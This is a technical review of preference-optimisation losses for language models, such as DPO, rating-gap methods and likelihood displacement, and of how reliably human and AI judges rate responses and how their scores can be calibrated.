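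Two features of the design may have reduced the value of the gaps. Because the preferred response was always the best of several, near ties and doubtful labels were probably less common than in UltraFeedback. The hyperparameter search for RPO could also multiply the ratings by up to 100. With a large multiplier, every target probability is close to 1 and RPO approaches DPO, so the search may have selected something close to DPO. The study did not include RDPO or any other loss whose margin depends on the gap, so it doesn't contradict the Arena-Hard results for RDPO, but it shows how well DPO can perform after proper tuning.

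Generating new responses during training made a larger difference than the choice between DPO and RPO. It raised RPO's win rate on similar prompts from 70.2% to 78.6% for the smaller model and from 77.1% to 85.7% for the larger one. That gain depended on access to the judge. When Sun and colleagues replaced the judge with a reward model trained on the preference data, the smaller model's win rate dropped to 57.3%, well below that of ordinary DPO. Using four responses per prompt instead of two had no clear effect.

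Repeating the procedure also helped, with or without rating gaps. In each round, they generated and rated new responses with the latest model, then trained on them. Over three rounds of plain DPO, the smaller model's win rate rose from 68.0% to 76.1% and then to 83.0%.

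## What happens to the model during training

Win rates describe a model only at the end of training. Several studies also tracked the probabilities of individual responses during training, to see which responses became more or less likely and which pairs caused the changes.

### Likelihood displacement

During training, the probability of the preferred response often falls, and the policy gap h widens because the rejected response loses probability faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss also falls. Other responses must then gain probability. Displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

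In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues asked models to answer in one token whether they agreed with a statement in the prompt. They first fine-tuned three models to give the preferred answer, then applied DPO to a single random prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained |
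|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of No; Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of No; Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of Sure; Maybe, No, Never |

In the third row, the displacement is harmless because the model only switched to another spelling of Yes. In the other rows, where the two answers mean nearly the same thing, some probability shifted to answers with the opposite meaning.

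The cause is how a language model scores tokens. At each position, the model computes a vector called the hidden embedding, and a token's score is the inner product of the hidden embedding and the token's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two words share, including their negative meaning.

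A one-dimensional example shows how training a model to prefer No to Never can also make Yes more likely. The token vectors are 1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never, and the starting probabilities are 10%, 85% and 5%. The direction from Never to No is positive, and so is Yes. After a step of size 1 in that direction, No has 53%, Yes has 46% and Never has 1%. The log-odds of No over Never have risen by 1, which lowers the loss, but Yes has gained 36 percentage points. Training also changes the token vectors, which favours No, so the outcome in a real model depends on the relative size of the two effects.

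For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts displacement. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

The derivation simplifies by treating the hidden embeddings as free parameters, but the CHES score predicted displacement well in tests. Razin and colleagues trained models on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs chosen from five points in the distribution of CHES scores. Preferred responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subsets. Neither the number of edits between the two responses nor the similarity of their last hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

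Length strongly affects the score, because more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, a pair with a preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000. Swapping the labels would give −7,500. Pairs with a longer rejected response therefore tend to be the risky ones.

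### When displacement removes refusals

Razin and colleagues also found catastrophic displacement in a realistic task, when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and the labels favoured refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

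The refusal rate probably drops for the same reason as with No and Never, because a comparison between two refusals moves the model away from what they have in common. Training only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal had a similar effect. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding a term that rewards imitation of the preferred response also raised it, but by less.

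### Whether rating gaps reduce displacement

A rating gap g constrains only the difference between two implicit rewards, so both rewards can still fall together. Razin and colleagues analyse losses that are convex functions of the difference in log-probability, where the function may vary between pairs. Their analysis covers IPO and REBEL, and also RDPO, Distilled DPO and the soft-label loss, because g affects only the shape of the function. In the one-token experiments, IPO caused displacement, as DPO did.

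With a single pair and very small steps, all these losses move the model along the same path because their gradients point in the same direction. The value of g changes only the speed and, for gap-matching losses, the stopping point. In the one-dimensional example, suppose that No is rated 0.5 points above Never. At β = 0.1, the squared loss reaches its minimum when the log-odds of No over Never have risen by 5. At that point, No has a probability of 0.04% and Yes has nearly all the rest. At β = 1, the log-odds need to rise by only 0.5, and No still has a probability of 74%. A finite target can therefore limit displacement, but only if it is small relative to β.

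When the model trains on many pairs, rating gaps also change how much each pair contributes. Two refusals would have nearly equal safety ratings, so at the start of training the soft-label loss would give them almost no weight, whereas DPO gives them as much as any other pair. Giving such pairs less weight should help if similar responses usually have small rating gaps.

There is some evidence that pairs with small rating gaps do not contain more similar responses. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a separate embedding model to measure the distance between the two responses in each UltraFeedback pair. Responses with smaller rating gaps tended to be further apart. Pang, Zhu and colleagues suspect a weakness in the embedding model, and Razin and colleagues had already found that simple similarity measures predict displacement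 poorly. A direct comparison of rating gaps with CHES scores would be more informative. So would the probabilities of the training responses under RDPO and ML-RDPO, but Viano and colleagues report only win rates for these methods.

### When the preferred response should become less probable

As Viano and colleagues argue, it can be right for the preferred response to become less likely when both responses are poor. But this helps only if the probability moves to better responses, and a loss based on h does not control where it moves.

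Noise contrastive alignment, the 2024 method that keeps preferred responses from falling, sets a separate target for each response. For K responses to a prompt, it converts the ratings into shares p₁, …, p_K that sum to 1, with each share proportional to the exponential of the rating divided by a chosen temperature. Writing r_i for the implicit reward β log u_i, the loss is

−Σ [p_i log σ(r_i) + (1/K) log σ(−r_i)].

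Setting the derivative to zero gives the target r_i = log(K · p_i). At a temperature of one rating point, the targets are 0.22 and −0.28 for the close pair, and 0.64 and −2.36 for the wide pair. The targets differ by 0.5 and 3, the same as the rating gaps, so this is a gap-matching loss that also fixes the level of each implicit reward.

In a pair, the preferred response always has a share of at least one half, so its target is never negative. Ratings of 3 and 2 give the same targets as ratings of 9 and 8, 0.38 and −0.62. The method therefore raises the probability of a poor response if the alternative is worse, and Viano and colleagues object to this. Using more responses per prompt can correct it. If one prompt has responses rated 9, 8, 3 and 2, the target for the response rated 3 is −4.9.

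Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, tested several methods that control individual probabilities. In their account, the probabilities of both responses tend to fall under DPO because the model forgets some of its earlier training, and once h is large the loss does not push them back up. Their own method, PRO, extends the comparison beyond the pair by treating all the responses outside the data set as one combined response. At the optimum, the combined response's probability is multiplied by some factor C, while the factor is above C for preferred responses and below C for rejected ones.

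Guo and colleagues trained the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia on dialogue data at β = 0.1. Under DPO, answers grew sharply longer and the win rate against the data set's preferred responses fell. Under PRO, length and win rate both stayed close to their first measured values. KTO also scores each response on its own, yet average length under KTO rose from 113.6 to 235.6 and the win rate fell by 6.64 points. When the researchers tried a range of β for each method, noise contrastive alignment and KTO both clearly outperformed DPO on this task.

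Results on UltraFeedback were less one-sided. With Mistral-7B, noise contrastive alignment scored 26.4% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 19.2% for DPO. On AlpacaEval, DPO was slightly ahead, with a length-controlled win rate of 18.4% against 17.2%. Noise contrastive alignment scored higher on several benchmarks, including IFEval, when it used four rated responses per prompt instead of two.

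Pang and colleagues found that several remedies for displacement did worse than DPO. Llama-3-8B had a length-controlled win rate of 9.4% on AlpacaEval after DPO. Three losses meant to keep the preferred response's probability from falling (Cal-DPO, DPOP and DPO with an imitation term) scored between 4.3% and 4.6%. Keeping the 90% of pairs selected by CHES score gave 8.1%, and keeping 50% gave 6.2%. The comparison somewhat favours DPO, because Pang and colleagues used another project's released DPO model but trained the alternatives themselves. Even so, the result fits Razin and colleagues' view that displacement is often benign in general instruction data. The clearest evidence of harm comes from refusal training.

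### Pairs that the model already ranks correctly

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, argue that in DPO, pairs the model already ranks correctly influence training too much and the other pairs influence it too little. They call the first problem overfitting and the second underfitting.

h measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, so a pair's starting weight doesn't depend on whether the reference model ranks it correctly. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response e³⁰ times the probability of the preferred one. After training has improved the preferred response's odds by a factor of e²⁰, h is 2 at β = 0.1 and DPO's gradient weight has fallen to 0.12, even though the rejected response is still e¹⁰ times as probable as the preferred one. RDPO with β/β₁ = 1 would give the pair a weight of 0.73 if its rating gap were 3, but only 0.18 if the gap were 0.5. It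 would give the same weights to pairs with the same h and rating gaps that the reference model had ranked correctly from the start.

Ranking by raw probability is a debatable goal, since a long response can be less probable than a short one for reasons unrelated to quality. AMaPO therefore follows SimPO in dropping the reference model and averaging log-probabilities over tokens. Let s be β times the difference between the two averages, and let μ and d be the mean and standard deviation of s over the current batch. AMaPO computes

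γ = max(0, μ(μ − s)/d)

and subtracts a margin of β · e^γ from s if γ is above zero. Otherwise there is no margin.

Whether a pair gets a margin depends on whether its s is above or below the batch average, although Deng and colleagues describe the margin as applying only to wrongly ranked pairs. With β = 3, μ = 1 and d = 0.5, a pair with s = 1.1 has no margin and a gradient weight of 0.25. A pair with s = 0.9 has a margin of 3.7 and a weight of 0.94, although the model ranks both pairs correctly. If the batch average is negative, the printed formula does the reverse of what was intended, giving margins to the pairs above average and none to those below. The margin does not depend on ratings, so the close pair and the wide pair have the same margin whenever they have the same s.

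Deng and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. On UltraFeedback test pairs, Llama-3-8B reached 64.7% with DPO, 78.1% with SimPO and 77.3% with AMaPO. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 69.7%, 78.0% and 79.3%. Most of the gain over DPO therefore appears without AMaPO's adaptive margin. AMaPO did better than SimPO on harder pairs in which the preferred response has the worse style, but Llama-3-8B trained with AMaPO still ranked only 25.4% of them correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

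The evidence against training on well-ranked pairs is also mixed. When Deng and colleagues gave those pairs a margin too, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 26.3% to 22.3% for the base Llama-3-8B but rose from 46.1% to 48.6% for the instruction-tuned version. In another test they raised β, which scales both s and the margin. Performance improved up to about β = 3 and then declined, while the typical probability of preferred responses fell. Stronger margins may therefore also increase displacement.

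### Pairs with small rating gaps

Many developers discard pairs with small rating gaps as noise. Results from Pang and colleagues support this practice. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap, sampled 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with DPO. With wider rating gaps, the training loss fell faster, the policy gaps grew larger, and the model scored higher on AlpacaEval.

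This design does not separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the preferred response's quality. On a scale from 1 to 10, a pair with a gap of 6 must have a preferred response rated at least 7, but a gap of 0.5 can occur at any level. Pairs with wide gaps may therefore be more useful partly because their preferred responses are better. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) supports this explanation, finding that the quality of the preferred response matters much more than that of the rejected response.

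Pang and colleagues tried to test the effect of quality separately, using 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same rating, either high or low. For Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate was 2.7% with high-rated pairs and 2.9% with low-rated pairs. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 4.2% and 3.3%. These differences are too small to interpret. The choice of preferred response in a tied pair is arbitrary, so the test is little help in understanding pairs with a real difference.

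Pang and colleagues propose MixDPO, which keeps the small-gap pairs. It first applies DPO to the other pairs, from the widest gap to the narrowest, then trains the model to imitate the preferred responses in the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. Imitation directly raises the probability of the preferred response without comparing it to a similar one.

For Llama-3-8B, MixDPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from DPO's 9.4% to 14.4%, and the uncorrected win rate from 16.8% to 36.7%. But the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. For Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 5.1% to 7.7%, and the Arena-Hard win rate was almost unchanged. In an ablation, sorting the pairs and imitating the difficult ones each helped, though imitation mainly improved the length-controlled score and slightly lowered the uncorrected one.

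The choice of threshold matters a great deal:

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Uncorrected win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5 | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| MixDPO, threshold 1 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Imitation of all preferred responses | 0.3 | 1.7 |

At a threshold of 1.5, about half of the data is used for imitation and most of the benefit disappears. Pairs with gaps between 0.5 and 1.5 therefore seem more useful as comparisons than as examples to copy. UltraFeedback's preferred responses can be too weak to imitate and still be better than the rejected ones, so the last row does not contradict *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. DPO may depend on the comparison and may also benefit from better preferred responses.

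Another test swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, so that the model trained with DPO on the pairs with the smallest gaps. The length-controlled win rate dropped from 14.4% to 8.7%. Either using DPO on those pairs does considerable damage, or the results vary a lot between runs. Pang and colleagues give standard errors for the choice of prompts, but not for repeated training runs.

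Evidence on discarding difficult pairs is also inconsistent. SelectiveDPO drops pairs on which a model has a high validation loss, which tend to have small rating gaps. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, its uncorrected win rate was 30.4%, nearly double DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was 8.9%, slightly below DPO's. On the instruction-tuned version, its length-controlled win rate was 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO. Kim and colleagues had earlier found that removing small-gap pairs helped on noisy Reddit preferences but hurt on UltraFeedback. Developers therefore have more reason to reduce the weight of these pairs, as soft labels do, than to discard them.

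### Trade-offs between prompts

In Whitfill and Slocum's DPO run, loss rose on 27 of 100 validation examples. Every pair starts at h = 0, so a higher loss means that h has become negative and the implicit rewards contradict the label. The result is therefore equivalent to 73% accuracy on held-out pairs, a simpler reading than Whitfill and Slocum's, which takes it as evidence of trade-offs between prompts. With only 100 examples, the 95% confidence interval for the share that worsened runs from about 18% to 36%.

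Even a model with exactly the right policy gaps would contradict some labels, because judges sometimes choose the lower-rated response. If a rating point is worth one unit of reward, they do so in 38% of close pairs and 5% of wide pairs. On an equal mix of the two, the model would have a higher loss than at the start of training on 21% of examples. Some of Whitfill and Slocum's examples worsened steadily during training, but wrong labels would also produce this pattern. The measurement also used fixed responses, so it does not show that the model's own answers to those prompts became worse.

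Whitfill and Slocum trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback responses scored by a reward model, which they treated as the true reward. DPO used only the order of the scores, while the squared loss (h − g)² used the gap between them. On 1,000 validation pairs, the two did about equally well when the gap was small, and the squared loss did better when it was medium or large. The squared loss also raised the average reward of the model's answers 50% more than DPO did, and it reached a higher average reward after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000.

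Sun and colleagues found the opposite ranking when a single reward model supplied the ratings and judged the results. This may be partly because they counted wins, which treats every improvement alike, whereas an average reward gives more credit for large improvements. They also tuned the losses more thoroughly.

Whitfill and Slocum repeated the comparison using the amounts that people said they would pay for the better response. DPO and the squared loss produced the preferred response about equally often, in 51.1% and 51.6% of cases. When cases were weighted by the stated amounts, the figures were 52.8% for DPO and 56.7% for the squared loss. The squared loss did better than DPO on differences of substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse on differences of style (55.6% against 66.7%). Rating gaps should produce this kind of trade-off, but Whitfill and Slocum give no standard errors for these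 figures.

### Measured effects of the choice of divergence

Replacing the KL penalty with another divergence changes how training distributes probability across responses. In the f-DPO experiments by Wang and colleagues, the usual reverse KL penalty gave high rewards but the least varied text. Jensen–Shannon kept most of the reward and gave slightly more variety than reverse KL, while forward KL gave more varied text at lower rewards. The same β restrains a model more under some divergences than others, so part of this pattern may reflect how far each model moved from its starting point.

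Huang and colleagues tested whether the χ² term in χPO reduces over-optimisation, in which further training on the same data makes the model worse. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts. DPO's win rate fell with more passes over the data, most severely when β was small, and χPO's fell less, which agrees with their theory.

Neither study used rating gaps, nor did the SquaredPO experiments by Pipano and colleagues. Viano and colleagues encountered numerical instability when they added χ² to RDPO, but they give no measurements of it. Therefore, none of these studies shows what happens when a developer combines a non-KL penalty with rating gaps.

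The instability could be worse for gap-matching losses than for margin losses. Suppose a preferred response of 200 tokens becomes about 3.5% more probable per token, so that its probability ratio is about 1,000, while the rejected response's ratio stays at 1. With β = 0.1 and the logarithmic link, h is 0.69, slightly above the close pair's target of 0.5. With the link u + log u, h is about 100, and the squared loss has a gradient of about 20,000 with respect to the preferred response's log-probability, compared with 0.04 under the logarithmic link. RDPO's gradient would be almost zero at the same point, because its loss does not penalise overshooting. A developer combining χ² with gap matching would probably need to limit h, as χPO does, or use soft labels, whose gradient with respect to h never exceeds 1.

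## Studies of how people and AI judges rate responses

Every loss that uses the rating gap g does arithmetic with it. The squared loss, for example, sets a target policy gap six times as wide for the wide pair (g = 3) as for the close pair (g = 0.5), regardless of the prompt and the rater. This makes sense only if a gap of 2 means twice as much as a gap of 1, and if a given gap means the same for every prompt and rater.

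### Ordinal and interval scales

Numbers on an ordinal scale, like finishing positions in a race, show only order. On an interval scale, like temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences also stand for equal amounts. We can replace ordinal numbers with any others in the same order without changing what they mean, but with interval numbers we can only add the same amount to them all or multiply them all by the same positive factor.

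Suppose that ratings from 1 to 10 are merely ordinal, and that a wide pair of responses is rated 9 and 6 and a close pair 8 and 7.5. We could relabel 6, 7.5, 8 and 9 as 6, 6.1, 8.9 and 9 without losing any information. The close pair's gap would grow from 0.5 to 2.8, almost as large as the wide pair's gap of 3. It could never become larger than the wide pair's, because 7.5 and 8 both lie between 6 and 9. But if one pair were rated 3 and 2 and the other 9 and 8, relabelling could make either gap the larger one.

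Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a model that shows where unequal steps come from. A response has a hidden quality θ, and the judge has a threshold b_k for each rating k:

P(rating is at least k) = σ(a · (θ − b_k)),

where a measures how sharply the judge distinguishes quality. If a judge's thresholds for ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −2, −1, 0 and 2, the step from the threshold for 4 to the threshold for 5 covers twice as much quality as the step before it. Rating gaps are proportional to quality only if the thresholds are evenly spaced.

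Raters can also differ in how harshly they score and how much of the scale they use. If one rater always scores two points lower than another, the rating gap g is unaffected as long as the same person rates both responses. But if one rater uses the whole scale and another stays between 6 and 8, the same difference in quality gives a much larger g from the first rater.

### Asking for amounts of money

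Whitfill and Slocum chose money as their unit because it has a natural meaning. Their data set, CardinalPrefs, contains more than 25,000 judgements of response pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and from Anthropic's dialogue data. Labellers picked the better response and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one. For part of the data, labellers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

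Five people, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, did the labelling. They reported that naming an amount took about 6 to 10% more time per item than only choosing a response. Some people name larger amounts than others, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. This works if all labellers see a similar mix of pairs. If one labeller had mostly medical questions, the division would shrink important differences to the size of everyone else's.

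In two examples that show the range of amounts, a labeller gave 0.13 for a slightly more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family", and 6.34 for a proper answer to a question about data structures. The rejected response in the second case was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error code, so the high amount is sensible for these two texts but probably reflects a fault in preparing the data.

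Whitfill and Slocum tested whether the amounts add information beyond the ranking of the responses. They trained one model with DPO and another with the squared loss (h − w)², where w is the normalised amount. On held-out pairs, the squared-loss model's squared error in predicting the amounts was 55.92% lower than the DPO model's.

This measure favours the model trained on it. If DPO's policy gaps were exactly twice the stated amounts on every pair, they would contain all the information about strength, yet their error would be (2w − w)² = w², the same as for a model with a policy gap of 0 everywhere. The researchers matched the spread of the amounts to that of a Bradley–Terry model, but DPO does not keep the policy gaps at that spread. A correlation, or an error computed after rescaling each model's gaps, would have been fairer.

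### Training on the stated amounts

Whitfill and Slocum avoided this problem in a small experiment by having people judge the result directly. They took two models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers said which response they preferred on each prompt and by what amount, and then which model they preferred as a whole. Training adjusted only the share of each model in a mixture. If each model gives one fixed answer per prompt, DPO here favours the model that wins more prompts, and the squared loss favours the one with the larger total amount.

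The squared loss favoured the right model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where the squared loss was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because either choice counts as right when the labeller likes both models equally. They imply about 12 such ties. In the other 36 cases, the squared loss was right 32 times and DPO 4 times.

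Adding up the amounts across prompts predicted the overall choice better than counting wins did, which is the best evidence that the amounts measure something real. But if the same labeller gave both, the result may partly show that people are consistent with numbers they have just written down. The researchers also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

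The results of full training with Mistral-7B are less clear. The squared loss had a win rate of 5.9% against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, compared with 3.8% for DPO. Whitfill and Slocum describe this as almost 55% more wins, but the difference is about ten wins on 500 prompts, which could be chance. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning differed by less than half a point.

The size of the advantage also depends heavily on β. At β = 0.01, the squared loss produced the preferred response in 65.0% of cases and DPO in 50.0%, while at β = 0.25 both did so in 34.0%. With cases weighted by the stated amounts, the squared loss led by 28.4 points at β = 0.01, 3.9 at β = 0.1 and 5.4 at β = 0.25. The direction is consistent, but these runs are a poor guide to how much a developer would gain.

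Nobody paid the stated amounts, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which stated and actual payments were broadly similar. Even if people exaggerate, dividing by the standard deviation removes any exaggeration that is the same for every pair. The amounts would distort a loss only if people exaggerated more for some kinds of improvement than for others, such as those that seem morally important.

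The small number of labellers is a more serious limit. Only one person gave an amount for each training pair, so errors cannot average out within a pair. On a small separate set that several people labelled, agreement was about 67%. If this is the share of pairs on which two labellers chose the same response, and each labeller is equally reliable on every pair, one labeller picks the better response about 79% of the time. We do not know how well the labellers agreed on the amounts.

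### Preference strength in the HelpSteer data

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators first rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. The researchers coded these choices as 1, 2 or 3, with a plus or minus sign to show which response was preferred. Annotators could reject both responses as invalid, but they could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look harder at small differences.

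Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.489 for the raw judgements and rose to 0.843 when they kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and removed pairs on which even these differed by more than two steps. Also removing pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.878.

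The filtering itself produces much of this increase. If five annotators answer −3, 1, 1, 2 and 3, the filter keeps 1, 1 and 2 and records a slight preference, discarding the answer of the annotator who strongly preferred the other response. The raw figure of 0.489 is therefore a better measure of how reliably one person judges the strength of a preference.

In these data, the difference in helpfulness ratings had a 0.90 correlation with the preference score, partly because annotators gave their preference right after rating both responses. The rating difference was 3 or 4 for 93.4% of strong preferences and 1 for 58.0% of slight ones. Larger rating gaps therefore tend to mean stronger preferences. But both scales might be only ordinal, and comparing them cannot show that the steps on either are equal.

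Annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the rating scale was too coarse to show these preferences. A gap-matching loss that used only these ratings would have a target of zero for all of these pairs. RDPO would have a margin of zero and treat them as DPO does, which is better here if the labels come from the direct preferences.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 judgements of the same kind from over 6,400 annotators. After similar filtering, kappa was 0.890. The groups of annotators used the strength scale very differently, as the table shows.

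| Data | Annotation company | Source of prompts | Most common judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | near 0 |
| HelpSteer3, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat | near −2 and 2 |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | near −2 and 2 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | near 0 |

Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgements, or that the ShareGPT prompts were easier and gave less varied responses. Neither explanation is enough alone, because Scale AI also supplied the cautious judgements in HelpSteer2-Preference, and the code prompts also came from ShareGPT. Whatever the cause, "better" from one group of annotators may mean the same as "slightly better" from another. Khorasani and colleagues used the strength grades as evenly spaced margins in HelpSteer3, but these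 distributions make even spacing doubtful.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also compared ways of using the strength grade m in training. One subtracts it inside the logistic function, as a margin loss does. Another multiplies the ordinary loss by it, which has the same effect as repeating a strong preference m times. Reward models trained from scratch scored 92.7% on RewardBench with multiplication and 91.5% with either the margin or the ordinary loss. With DPO, the strength grades made no measurable difference. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were 40.4% without the grade, 41.1% with the margin and 41.0% with multiplication, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard, all three trained models were within 0.3 points of each other and about three points below the starting model.

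### Ties and coarse scores from AI judges

Language models that rate one response at a time often give both responses in a pair the same rating. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models rate responses to 5,000 prompts and compared the results with GPT-4's preferences.

| Judge and scale | Same order as GPT-4 (%) | Tie (%) | Opposite order (%) |
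|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 |

A finer scale reduced ties, but many of the pairs it separated were ranked in the wrong order. When the weaker judge gave two responses different ratings, their order was close to random. Choi and colleagues found a similar limit in ratings of dialogue. Ratings were more reliable on a five-point scale than on a three-point one, but a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

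The ratings in Girrbach and colleagues' study also clustered near the top of the scale. Two strong judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8 out of 10. The ratings of two good responses can then differ by only a point or two, however different the responses are. Ratings of the same response varied between runs. Across ten sampled ratings, even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70 to 80% of the time.

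A printed rating leaves out most of the judge's assessment. A language model judge assigns a probability to each possible rating before it writes one. Suppose it gives one response an 8 with 60% probability and a 9 with 40%, and another response an 8 with 60% and a 7 with 40%. The most likely rating is 8 for both, but the averages are 8.4 and 7.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason ratings conflict with direct comparisons. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the average consistently outperforms the most likely rating, which produces the most ties. The advantage shrinks when the judge reasons in writing first, because it then puts nearly all the probability on one number.

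Girrbach and colleagues found that averaging ratings weighted by the judge's probabilities, or using the judge's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether a response is good, improved accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points. A developer can compute such averages only with access to the judge's probabilities, which an existing data set of printed ratings does not contain.

Ties can also be useful training data if the loss has a place for them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use a 1967 model by Rao and Kupper in which a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold t. The three probabilities are

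P(y_w wins) = σ(h − t), P(y_l wins) = σ(−h − t), P(tie) = 1 − P(y_w wins) − P(y_l wins).

The first expression is the same as in a margin loss with a fixed margin. Including the tie also addresses the earlier objection that margin losses don't model all of the rater's possible answers. Chen and colleagues set t = log 3, so that equally good responses tie half the time. The close pair, with a policy gap of 0.5, would tie 48% of the time, and the wide pair, with a gap of 3, would tie 11% of the time.

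The tie-aware losses push h towards zero for pairs labelled as ties. In translation and summarisation, adding near-tied pairs to the training data lowered performance with ordinary DPO but not with the tie-aware losses. These pairs were selected using automatic scores or a DPO model, so the experiments do not show how the losses would handle ties that raters declare.

### Calibrating an AI judge's scores

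Calibration maps a judge's scores to the ratings people would give. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) does this by matching percentiles. If 80% of a judge's ratings are at or below 8 and 80% of the human ratings are at or below 6, the judge's 8 becomes a 6. The paper compares this method with others on five data sets, including HelpSteer2, with judges including GPT-5 and Kimi K3. Of the 17 methods tested, 14 brought the scores significantly closer to human ratings.

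Calibration did not improve the judges' ordering of responses. The median rank correlation with people was 0.494 both before and after. This is expected for methods like percentile matching, which can make two scores equal but cannot reverse their order. Calibration can still change rating gaps substantially. If it turned scores of 9, 8, 7.5 and 6 into 8, 6, 5 and 3, the gap between the middle two would double to 1, and the gap between the highest and lowest would grow from 3 to 5. These new gaps are on the human scale, whose steps may themselves be uneven.

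Choi and colleagues compared how people and seven AI judges used the helpfulness scale in HelpSteer2. They estimated the hidden quality of typical responses with the highest and lowest ratings, and the distance between the two was 1.58 to 1.86 times as large for the AI judges as for people. This ratio is only a rough guide, since noise in the human ratings could also make the distance for people look smaller. On a set of summaries, the AI judges' estimates of quality rose with the human ratings but at different rates, which suggests that both measured the same thing on different scales.

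A single map for the whole data set cannot correct scales that change from prompt to prompt. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, address this problem in search, where a language model judges how relevant documents are to a query. The judge first compares up to ten documents at a time, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the comparisons into scores. These scores separate similar documents well, but they have a different zero and a different unit for each query. The judge then answers the same five yes-or-no questions about each document, ranging from whether its topic is related to the query to whether it covers the topic in depth. These shared questions determine a shift α and a multiplier τ for each query:

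calibrated score = τ · score + α.

The multiplier is always positive, so the order of the documents for a query never changes. Schmidt and colleagues tested the method by collecting 7,080 grades from 46 people. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The graders answered questions that were deliberately similar to the judge's, which probably helped.

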